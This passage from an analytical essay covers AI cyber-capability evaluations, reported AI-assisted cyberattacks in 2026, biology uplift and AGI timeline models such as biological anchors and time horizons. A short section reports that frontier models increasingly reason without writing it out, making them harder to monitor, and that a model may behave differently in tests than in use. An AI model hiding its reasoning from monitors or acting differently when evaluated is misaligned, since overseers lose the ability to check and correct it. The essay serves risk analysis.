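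A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the simulated attack in six of ten attempts. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the success rate per step would have risen from about 96 to 98 percent. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the overall success rate doubled, but the newer version also finished a second simulated attack that no earlier model had finished.

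These simulations had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the simulations resemble the table's columns without a defender. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access to the network. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks at 80 percent success. In November 2025 it put their doubling time at eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Its test set contained only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time, so the tests could no longer measure its limits.

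If an AI is equally likely to fail in each hour of work, doubling its time horizon has the same effect as halving the length of the task, so its new success rate is the square root of the old one. An AI that completed a project 0.08 percent of the time would complete it 3 percent of the time after one doubling, 17 percent after two and 41 percent after three. Three doublings take two years at the slower of AISI's rates and 14 months at the faster one. People following the time horizon could have predicted this steep rise.

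### The attacks of autumn 2026

AI was already carrying out real attacks by 2025. That September, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. But there was little sign of a general surge in British figures over the following year. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) classed 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that the centre handled 429 incidents the year before and put nearly half of them in that category. Unless the NCSC changed its definitions, serious incidents fell by more than half while AI was improving rapidly.

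In November the NCSC warned of a significant rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Some of the attacks had broken into systems or disabled services. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) reports that the attackers combined software designed for testing an organisation's own security with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The weaknesses they exploited were not new. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said that AI could find in minutes a weakness that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

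Japan has the best numbers. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. *Double Trouble*, a Nippon.com article, puts reports of unauthorised access at fewer than 200 a month from April to June, and at 830 in the first 16 days of October. Sada El-Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* (2026) gives 303 for September. The daily rate therefore rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in early October.

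In November the FBI warned about an AI tool that could take an attacker from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı* (2026) reports that hackers had used the tool against banks, governments, hospitals and energy companies, among others. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI was carrying out several stages of intrusions with little human involvement. That warning followed breaches of an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and systems at the Agriculture Department, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. Officials increasingly suspected hackers linked to China, but US agencies had not confirmed this and China denied it.

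### Was it a jump?

The number of attacks in Japan rose abruptly in October. *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* (2026) reports a separate count by the MM Research Institute, a market research firm, which found 49 percent more leaks from cyberattacks in January to September 2026 than in the same months of 2025. At that rate, the fivefold rise in the commission's daily figures would have taken about four years. The institute's count rose less, by 138 percent from September to October, according to TRT Haber's *Financial Times*. That rise would have taken about two years at the earlier rate. Either would be a sharp break from the trend, but AI Impacts counted a jump as a discontinuity only if it equaled at least ten years of growth at the previous rate.

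The commission's figures may overstate the rise in separate attacks, because one attack on a cloud provider can prompt reports from many of its customers. AI's share of the attacks is also uncertain. British and American agencies linked AI tools to particular incidents, whereas in Japan AI's role in many of the breaches is widely assumed.

Falling cost and wide access explain the surge better than a jump in AI's ability. There is no sign that such a jump caused it. AISI's tests had shown stronger abilities in April than the attackers needed in September, and the attackers exploited old weaknesses with cheap models. They needed models that were good enough and easy to get, and a convenient tool for directing them, all of which had become available by the summer.

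Ability also can't explain why countries fared so differently. An analyst quoted by TRT Haber found that Japan had about half as many reported cases per person as the United States from January to September, but 43 percent more in October. Hackers everywhere could use much the same models, so the difference probably reflects how well organisations had protected themselves, or which ones hackers chose to attack.

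The danger rose steeply, but only from a low level to a moderate one. The attacks were serious but nowhere near catastrophic, a term Grey and Segerie reserve for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population and spread across many regions. The Japanese leaks between April and mid-October exposed about 260 million personal records, but Sada El-Balad notes that this total may count some people several times. A data leak is also far less serious than a loss of electricity or hospital care. Four October leaks each affected more than 10 million people, compared with one in September, so the largest incidents became more common along with the small ones.

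### Biology

AI's knowledge of biology has improved greatly without a comparable rise in observed harm. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, tested 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

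These findings are compatible if the novices struggled mainly with hands-on lab work, which AI couldn't do for them and better advice does little to fix. However, the trial doesn't rule out a small benefit, and the AI models it used were more than a year old by December 2026.

Anthropic has since become more cautious. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers non-novel weapons. In November it judged that the stronger Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden change in advance. Both decisions concern what the models might help people do, and neither is evidence that anyone has used them to make such weapons.

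The lack of biological attacks is not very reassuring either. Thousands of cyberattacks happen every month, so a fivefold increase shows up within weeks. Biological attacks are very rare. If the yearly chance of one rose from 0.1 to 1 percent, the danger would be ten times as great, but there would still be about a 90 percent chance of a decade without an attack.

### Danger that people notice late

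Even frequent attacks can go unnoticed for a while. The FBI's November advisory said hackers had been using the AI tool since at least August. If attacks double every month and people take three months to notice, attacks will be eight times as common by the time people notice as when they began. The danger would have grown at a constant rate, but people who had thought there was none would experience it as a jump.

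The two Japanese counts show a shorter delay. If the published totals belong to one series, the MM Research Institute found about 81 leaks in September and 31 in the first 13 days of October, which looked normal. By the end of the month it had counted 193. The government commission had already received hundreds of reports by mid-October, probably because companies tell the commission before the public.

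Testing AI before people misuse it should give earlier warning, but tests can overstate or understate the danger. AISI's simulations make attacks too easy by leaving out defenders. Its time-horizon tests limit how much computation models can use so that AISI can compare them over the years, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use.

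Outsiders can't test the strongest models until companies give them access. METR's work at Anthropic covered several models that the public had never seen. A model's name is also a poor guide to its abilities, since the two versions of Mythos Preview performed quite differently.

AI is also becoming harder to oversee. In May 2026 AISI published a report on whether this would happen, and in December it reported that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. They increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which people had used to check what the models were doing. AISI thinks no other method can yet fully replace reading this reasoning.

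### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think people and institutions will usually have time to adapt. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. In their view, AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, so even a sudden improvement in a laboratory has little effect until people build products around it and change how they work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but only for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a health-software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

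They don't expect companies to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for advertising or fraud. They would rather strengthen defences elsewhere, such as email filters, secure software and checks on people who buy dangerous materials. Companies can also use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers find them.

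The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes much of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claims that people will adopt advanced AI slowly and that AI's rate of progress is strictly limited. But Kapoor and Narayanan had already accepted an important part of the objection for cyberattacks, writing in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case for gradual danger therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how quickly society can strengthen its defences.

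Researchers disagree about whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character* (2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says AI could change the balance in ways that are "both significant and difficult to measure". It also repeats the common argument that attackers have the advantage because they need to succeed only once, while defenders must protect everything. If a company has 100 exposed systems and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a usable weakness, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one has. But an attacker has to get every step of an attack right, so a company that can't fix every weakness can still watch for intruders and stop an attack by catching one step.

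CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warned that new AI might favor attackers, although earlier AI had mostly helped defenders. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* expects attackers to gain in the short term and defenders in the long term. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar pattern on the early internet, when teenagers could bring down leading e-commerce sites until better software, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws reduced the danger. They thought AI might upset the balance again, and named schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as at real risk.

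The autumn attacks support their advice more than their expectation of gradual change. The attackers mostly exploited weaknesses that ordinary security measures could have removed, so defences outside the model would have helped a great deal, but many organisations had not put those measures in place. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that organisations had "got away with doing tech on the cheap" for decades.

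Slow adoption may protect people's jobs, but it can also make danger rise faster. Hospitals and small firms are slow to adopt defences for the same reasons they are slow to adopt anything else, while a criminal can switch to a new tool in an afternoon. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that the NCSC sees a widening gap between organisations that use AI for defence and those with weak security. The UK's plan for automated national cyber defence is a five-year programme, while open models match the best closed ones within months.

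A fair test of the normal-technology view is whether the surge proves temporary. This period will look much like the early internet if attacks become less successful as organisations repair old weaknesses. But if each generation of models finds new weaknesses before people have repaired the last ones, the danger could keep rising in steps.

So far, biology fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument better. They point out that an attacker must still get materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skill, and that society can put obstacles in the way of each without restricting AI. The trial of novices is consistent with this. But if only one or two difficult steps limit the danger, it could rise abruptly when somebody finds a way past them, even if AI's knowledge of biology has hardly changed.

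## How ignorance of AI's difficulty becomes uncertainty about dates

To forecast when AI will reach some level of ability, people need to know how much work remains and how fast researchers are getting through it. Researchers can measure past progress, but the remaining work is much harder to estimate, and serious guesses about it have differed by a factor of trillions.

### Gap and pace

Suppose that AI at the stated level takes an amount of effort D, and that people can currently manage E. "Effort" could mean computing power, research or some combination of the two. If the effort people can manage grows by g orders of magnitude (factors of ten) each year, it reaches E × 10^(gt) after t years. Setting this equal to D and solving for t gives

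years to arrival = log₁₀(D/E) ÷ g

The logarithm is the gap, meaning the number of orders of magnitude still needed, and g is the pace at which people close it.

Two people in 2006 might agree that the pace is 0.25 a year, so that effort grows about 1.8-fold annually, but disagree about how much effort AI needs. One who thinks it needs ten times as much as people can manage, a gap of 1, would expect it in four years, in 2010. One who thinks it needs a hundred billion times as much, a gap of 11, would expect it in 44 years, in 2050. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a disagreement about AI's difficulty could lead to a 40-year disagreement about when it will arrive.

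| Gap in 2006 | Arrival at 0.25 a year | Arrival at 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2010 | 2007 |
| 6 | 2030 | 2012 |
| 11 | 2050 | 2017 |

The two people's estimates of the difficulty differ by a factor of ten billion, but their dates differ by only forty years, because exponential growth takes the same time, here four years, to cover each factor of ten. If growth covered one factor of ten a year, their dates would differ by ten years.

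A mistake about the pace, by contrast, matters most to people who think AI is far away, because the resulting error is proportional to the length of the wait. If the pace is really 0.3 instead of 0.25, the person with a gap of 1 is wrong by eight months, and the person with a gap of 11 by more than seven years.

### Computation, data and missing ideas

The size of the gap depends partly on what counts as success. In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on arrival dates for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He suggested defining high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do 95 percent of occupations at least as well as the median worker, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. If the machine instead had to be as cheap as the worker, running costs might have to fall by another four orders of magnitude,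 which would take 16 more years at a rate of 0.25 orders of magnitude a year.

Computation is the easiest part of AI's difficulty to quantify, and many early forecasters estimated how much computation the brain does and then extrapolated the price of computers. Muehlhauser put very little weight on this method because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude and a good algorithm can make up for weak hardware. He observed that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain some time ago, but nobody knew how to build tiny robots that could find their own energy and make homes together in the wild.

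An AI also needs data to learn from, and some tasks provide it much more slowly than others. A prediction of the next word in a text can be checked immediately, but a company's strategy might take a year to show results. If training takes a trillion such trials, the length of each one greatly affects the computation required.

Missing ideas are even harder to count, because nobody can list discoveries that haven't been made yet. They also have no common unit, since one idea might halve the computation that AI needs, while another might make possible something that no amount of computation could have achieved before. In the formula, the gap would be infinite without that second idea and perhaps quite small with it. Muehlhauser found that forecasters did allow for the difficulty of software, but every allowance he had seen seemed to be based on intuition. His own 70 percent interval for the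 wait ran from about 10 to 120 years.

Learning more about AI has not removed this problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), thought two weaknesses of current AI might be serious: it doesn't keep learning as it works, and it needs far more data than a person does. He saw some progress on both but couldn't tell whether it had covered most of the distance to human level or only a small fraction. He also wasn't sure AI would need either improvement to take over most AI research.

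### Counting the years without success

We can avoid counting ideas by asking how long research fields usually take to reach their goals. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) works out what someone should believe if they went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and each year learned only how much effort had gone into AI and whether anyone had built AGI. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

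In the simplest version, as Epoch AI explains, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, someone who starts out thinking every possible chance equally likely, and then sees n failures in a row, should give the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20 percent chance in the 16 years to 2036.

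Davidson rejected this answer because of what it implies about 1956. With no failures yet, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50 percent chance in the very first year and a 91 percent chance in the first ten. He therefore replaced the 2 with a number X, chosen so that the chance in the first year is 1/X. With the other settings he preferred, the chance of success within the next m years, after n failures, is

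m / (X + n + m − 1)

The chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 8.9 percent if X is 100, 4.2 percent (16/379) if X is 300, and 1.5 percent if X is 1,000. Later failures lower the estimate only slightly. If X is 300, six more years without AGI by his definition, through the end of 2026, reduce the yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370.

The answer therefore depends mostly on X, which he estimated from several kinds of past research. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years, and allowed for the fields that had failed. He also considered how rarely a technology transforms work and society, which suggested a yearly chance below 1 in 130. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, although he doubted that solving one resembles building AGI. He called all these arguments fairly weak and settled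 on a range of 100 to 1,000 for X.

A calendar year is also a strange unit for a trial, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson tried counting each 1 percent increase in the total research done so far as a trial, which raised his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4 to 8 percent. A similar method based on the computing power used to develop AI raised it to 15 percent. Counting trials by percentage increases amounts to being unsure of AGI's difficulty by orders of magnitude, much as in the formula for the gap. If research grows faster, more trials fit into each year, and AGI becomes more likely to arrive soon.

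Davidson combined these versions, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100. With other inputs he found plausible, the estimate for 2036 ranged from 1 to 18 percent.

These numbers are best treated as a starting point, as Davidson intended. The person in isolation doesn't know that AI can now finish a day's programming or prove famous conjectures, and anyone who does know should give AGI by 2036 a much higher chance. The method is more useful for correcting forecasts that are too low. In this model, seventy years of failure is only weak evidence that AGI is centuries away, though it may feel like strong evidence. A forecaster who puts the chance by 2036 well below 5 percent must therefore be relying mainly on a belief that AGI was always going to take hundreds or thousands of years.

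### Measuring the gap against biology

In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra tried to quantify the gap by asking when somebody would be able to afford to train a *transformative* model, one that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She split this into two questions: how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, and when that much computation would become affordable.

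Cotra answered the question about computation by comparing AI with the brain, the only proof that general intelligence is possible. But "the computation it took to train the brain" could mean anything from what one brain computes between birth and age 32 to everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons evolved. Between these extremes, she considered a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and estimated how much training it would need.

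The estimate for the neural network depended on how long the model must act before it is clear whether a change has made it better or worse. Cotra let this time vary from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and considered it her largest source of uncertainty. Another version used as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Epoch AI gives the weight she put on each of these "biological anchors" and the typical number of operations it implied. The last two columns of the table apply the gap formula, starting from the roughly 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

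| Anchor | Operations needed | Weight | Arrival if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year | Arrival if it grows 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, feedback within minutes | 10³² | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Neural network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, feedback within months or years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
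| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all the anchors were much too low. The anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude, or ten trillion times, but at a steady 3.6-fold growth a year the arrival dates differ by only 23 years. Her own dates were later and more spread out than those in the table because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025 and eventually reach a limit of 1 percent of the largest economy's output. She also expected prices to stop falling and algorithms to stop improving eventually. She gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031, a 50 percent chance by 2052, and a 22 percent chance of not arriving this century.

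### Where the biological anchors went wrong

Many critics attacked the anchors, and the evolutionary one is easy to criticize. To estimate all the computation in evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's. It's hard to see why the total computation done by those nervous systems should determine how hard AI is to build.

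In February 2026, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, found that the highest and lowest anchors in Cotra's report roughly cancelled out, so they had little effect on the forecast. Using only the anchor for a brain-sized network that gets feedback within hours or days would have given nearly the same dates. The report's big mistake was to underestimate the growth of effective compute, which is training computation scaled up to account for better algorithms. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year (0.56 orders of magnitude), but later measurements put the growth at 10.7-fold a year (1.03 orders of magnitude).

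Cotra was nearly right about how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between the pace she forecast and the faster actual pace. She expected them to become around 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't directly optimise a model that nobody had built.

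Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she had researched algorithmic progress very little and spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

Cotra had described her uncertainty about the gap in detail, but used single values for important parts of the pace. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised the report for this, which he thought made the forecast overconfident. Because the pace was wrong, even a wide range of gaps gave early dates too little probability. Cotra gave less than a 10 percent chance of arrival by the date that Astral Codex Ten, in 2026, considered the current median. When the analyst John Crox put the measured values into Davidson's later version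 of the model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

The error is small given how much Cotra had to guess, and it's encouraging that correcting one or two numbers makes such a difference. However, the corrected date is still a forecast. If the measured pace is right, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025 and reached about 10³⁰ operations by the end of 2026. No change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed, which suggests that the lifetime anchor was too low. We can't yet infer anything from this about the anchors between 10³² and 10⁴¹.

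Yudkowsky had objected to the whole method because he expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He thought that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a better approach first. Alexander thinks no such approach had appeared by 2026. He doesn't count the change in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering, although he accepts that time horizons grew faster afterwards. But Yudkowsky's argument required only that either deep learning or something else would work before the 2050s, so it remains a good reason to expect earlier dates than a calculation for any single approach gives.

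### Extending the time horizon

Forecasters can now measure what AI does instead of comparing it with brains. METR's time horizon is useful for this because it expresses difficulty in human working time. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls it the most useful framework for making test results intuitive. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches some required length is

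years to arrival = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

This is the same formula as before, with doublings in place of orders of magnitude.

AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* reports a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to 2025, and 3.5 months more recently. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives the same 3.5-month figure for 2025. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of about four months.

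Nobody knows which horizon AI would need to replace human programmers or researchers. Suppose it is either one month of human work or ten years. Ten years is 120 times as long, which is 6.9 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would reach the ten-year horizon about 28 months after the one-month horizon. If it doubles every seven months, the gap would be about 48 months.

We can turn this into dates by starting with the horizon of about 12 hours that AI Productivity reports for early 2026 and counting a month of work as 167 hours.

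| Required horizon | Doublings from 12 hours | Reached if doubling takes 4 months | Reached if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 3.8 | May 2027 | May 2028 |
| Ten years of work | 10.7 | September 2029 | May 2032 |

The earliest and latest dates in the table are only a few years apart, compared with decades in Cotra's forecast. However, the table leaves out several uncertainties. Redwood Research considered the big jump at the start of 2026 unreliable, and if the true horizon then was only six hours, every date in the table is later by one doubling time. The horizons are also for a 50% chance of success, while an employer might want a far more reliable worker.

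A bigger problem is that Naam found benchmark-based horizons were more than 30 times too long for real work. If that ratio stayed the same, AI would need five more doublings to reach a given horizon in real work than on benchmarks, which would take 20 months at the faster rate and 35 at the slower one. If AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, the delay would be longer.

People also disagree about whether the required horizon is long. Alexander points out that people can split most large projects into parts that take less than a year. If the average employee of an AI laboratory stays for less than a year, a series of workers with short horizons can evidently do the laboratory's work. This is a good argument that AI doesn't need a ten-year horizon, provided each worker can pick up where the last one stopped. It's weaker if the work depends on a few people who stay for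 years and understand the whole project.

Even the shape of the trend is uncertain. An AI that can outdo people on tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. So the AI Futures Project expects the doublings to get shorter eventually. Suppose each takes 10 percent less time than the last, starting at four months. The gap between the arrival dates for a one-month horizon and a ten-year horizon then falls from 28 months to about 14. Infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total, so AI would reach even an infinite horizon in mid-2029. The arrival date would therefore depend much less on which horizon AI needs than it does under steady doubling.

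### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model starts from METR's trend and adds the main factors that could speed it up or slow it down. It calculates how much effective compute AI would need to reach a chosen time horizon, then simulates how quickly a leading company would reach that amount.

The company's training compute depends mostly on investment and the supply of chips. The efficiency of its software depends on research, which needs programmers, experiments and what the forecasters call research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. As AI improves, it does more of the programming and later chooses more of the experiments, so progress in AI feeds back into research.

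The simulation passes through three stages:

1. AI becomes an automated coder, able to replace a leading company's entire programming staff.
2. Its research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher, which makes it a superhuman AI researcher and leaves human researchers with nothing to add.
3. AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, or until progress slows and has to wait for more computing power.

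The forecasters run the simulation many times with different inputs, which produces a range of dates. They say that measurements support only some of the inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

The shape of the time-horizon trend is one of the most influential inputs. Replacing Kokotajlo's accelerating trend with a steady one, with his other inputs unchanged, delayed the arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using the recent four-month doubling time for the steady trend brought the date forward to 2030. He also wasn't sure whether the required horizon, at 80 percent success, should be one month or a hundred years, a difference of about ten doublings.

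The assumed feedback from AI to research matters as well. The project had published an earlier model in April 2025. With Eli Lifland's inputs, replacing it with the new one moved the median date for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks this five-year delay down as follows:

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
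|---|---|
| New estimates of the time-horizon trend and other inputs | About 1 year later |
| Less help from AI before full automation, and diminishing returns to research | About 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year later |

Most of the delay came from changes in how the forecasters represented AI research, and part of the two-year item came from correcting a bug. Such changes are a good reason to distrust a narrow range from any single model, because the range covers uncertainty about the model's inputs but not mistakes in its structure. Lifland moved his own median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for possible mistakes and for a shortage of data that the model ignores.

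His range was also lopsided. He gave a 10 percent chance to arrival before mid-2027 and another 10 percent to arrival after 2085, so his early limit was only five years before the median and his late limit was more than fifty years after it. The AI Futures Project explains that the late dates are spread out because computing power and human labour grow more slowly in later years.

Suppose that progress closes one order of magnitude of the gap each year from the start of 2027, but slows to a quarter of that rate in 2033 because companies can't keep increasing their spending. A gap of five orders of magnitude closes in 2032. A gap of ten closes in 2049, instead of 2037 at the original pace. Anyone who thinks AI is a little harder than expected must therefore allow for a much later date.

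Other forecasts from the same approach add less evidence than they seem to. Thomas Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research by about 2032. But METR (2026) describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so any error in their shared assumptions would affect both. Kokotajlo's median also moved by more than a year within three months, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent critics test such models as severely as people test climate models.

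Kokotajlo would have preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, if good data existed, because he felt more comfortable guessing which speed-up corresponds to full automation than which time horizon does. In 2026 the forecasters added this method to the model, along with one based on company revenue. If AI currently doubles programmers' output, the output it adds doubles every five months, and full automation corresponds to 20 times the output without AI, then full automation would arrive in 21 months. If it required 40 times the output, it would take only about five months longer. The method's weakness is its estimate of the current speed-up, because programmers are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

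### How fast algorithms improve

Because an error about algorithms did so much damage to the biological anchors, later estimates of algorithmic progress matter. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, twice the figure in Alexander's retrospective and more than four times Cotra's original one. The table combines each estimate with the retrospective's figure for growth in the computing power used for training, 3.6-fold a year.

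| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Pace, with 3.6-fold growth in computing power | Time to close 13 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 0.67 a year | 19 years |
| 3-fold | 1.03 a year | 13 years |
| 6-fold | 1.33 a year | 10 years |

Cotra's lowest and highest anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, so the last column also gives the spread of dates between them.

These estimates depend on how people divide progress between algorithms and computing power. Suppose that matching a new model with the old algorithms would take a hundred times as much computation as its predecessor used. An outsider who believes the developer used ten times as much will conclude that better algorithms account for the other factor of ten. If the developer used only three times as much, algorithms account for a factor of about 33.

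Outsiders have probably made this kind of mistake. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the models the company released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He concluded that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI's abilities in recent years.

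Correcting the mistake changes what could slow progress down, but not the total pace, if the measurements of ability are right. If bigger training runs had produced most of the gains, a shortage of chips or money would soon delay AI. Algorithms could keep improving for longer without more chips or money, although Kaplan still thinks computing power, which researchers need for experiments, may be the most important resource for AI research. Forecasts also become harder for outsiders to check, because they can estimate how many chips a company buys but can't see its unpublished algorithms, which are among its most valuable secrets.

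Recent gains may not continue. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought time horizons had been growing faster largely because companies were rapidly increasing reinforcement learning. He thought they couldn't keep increasing it at the same rate once it used most of their training compute, so he expected progress to slow within a year or two. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic found the opposite there, at least on well-specified tasks, but the two years aren't over.

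### Closer dates and less time to correct them

When progress is faster, a disagreement about the size of the remaining gap, such as whether it is closer to 2 or 6 orders of magnitude, amounts to fewer years.

| Pace | Earliest arrival | Latest arrival | Spread | Cost of an error of one order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 a year | 8 years | 24 years | 16 years | 4 years |
| 1 a year | 2 years | 6 years | 4 years | 1 year |
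| 2 a year | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years | 6 months |

The latest predicted arrival is three times as far away as the earliest at every pace of progress, so the forecasters have learned no more about how hard AI is. Faster progress brings their dates closer together only because the work they disagree about takes less time.

Forecasters also have less time to discover a mistake when progress is faster. Suppose they think the gap is 4, and they take a year to notice that the pace is twice as fast as they thought. If they thought the pace was 0.1 a year, they expected AI in 40 years when it was really 20 years away, so they still have 19 years left. If they thought the pace was 1 a year, they expected AI in four years when it was really two years away, so they have only one year left.

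A change in the pace can take a year to notice. The studies behind the measurements take months, and METR's tests get more expensive as the tasks get longer, because human experts have to be paid to do them for comparison. Kokotajlo worried that METR might give up measuring time horizons by 2027. People might then be unable to tell whether horizons were still doubling steadily or had begun to grow much faster. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s, and suggest tracking several indicators continuously.

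Faster AI progress doesn't shorten the time needed to prepare a safeguard, unless AI speeds up that work too. At a pace of 0.25 a year, a safeguard that takes three years to prepare would be ready at least five years before advanced AI arrives, even if the gap is only 2. At a pace of 2 a year, the same safeguard would be two years late if the gap is 2 and just in time if the gap is 6.

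## How dated forecasts have turned out

AI research began with a forecast that was decades too early. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which took place the following year and gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance within two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions or improve themselves. Researchers were still working on those problems at the end of the century.

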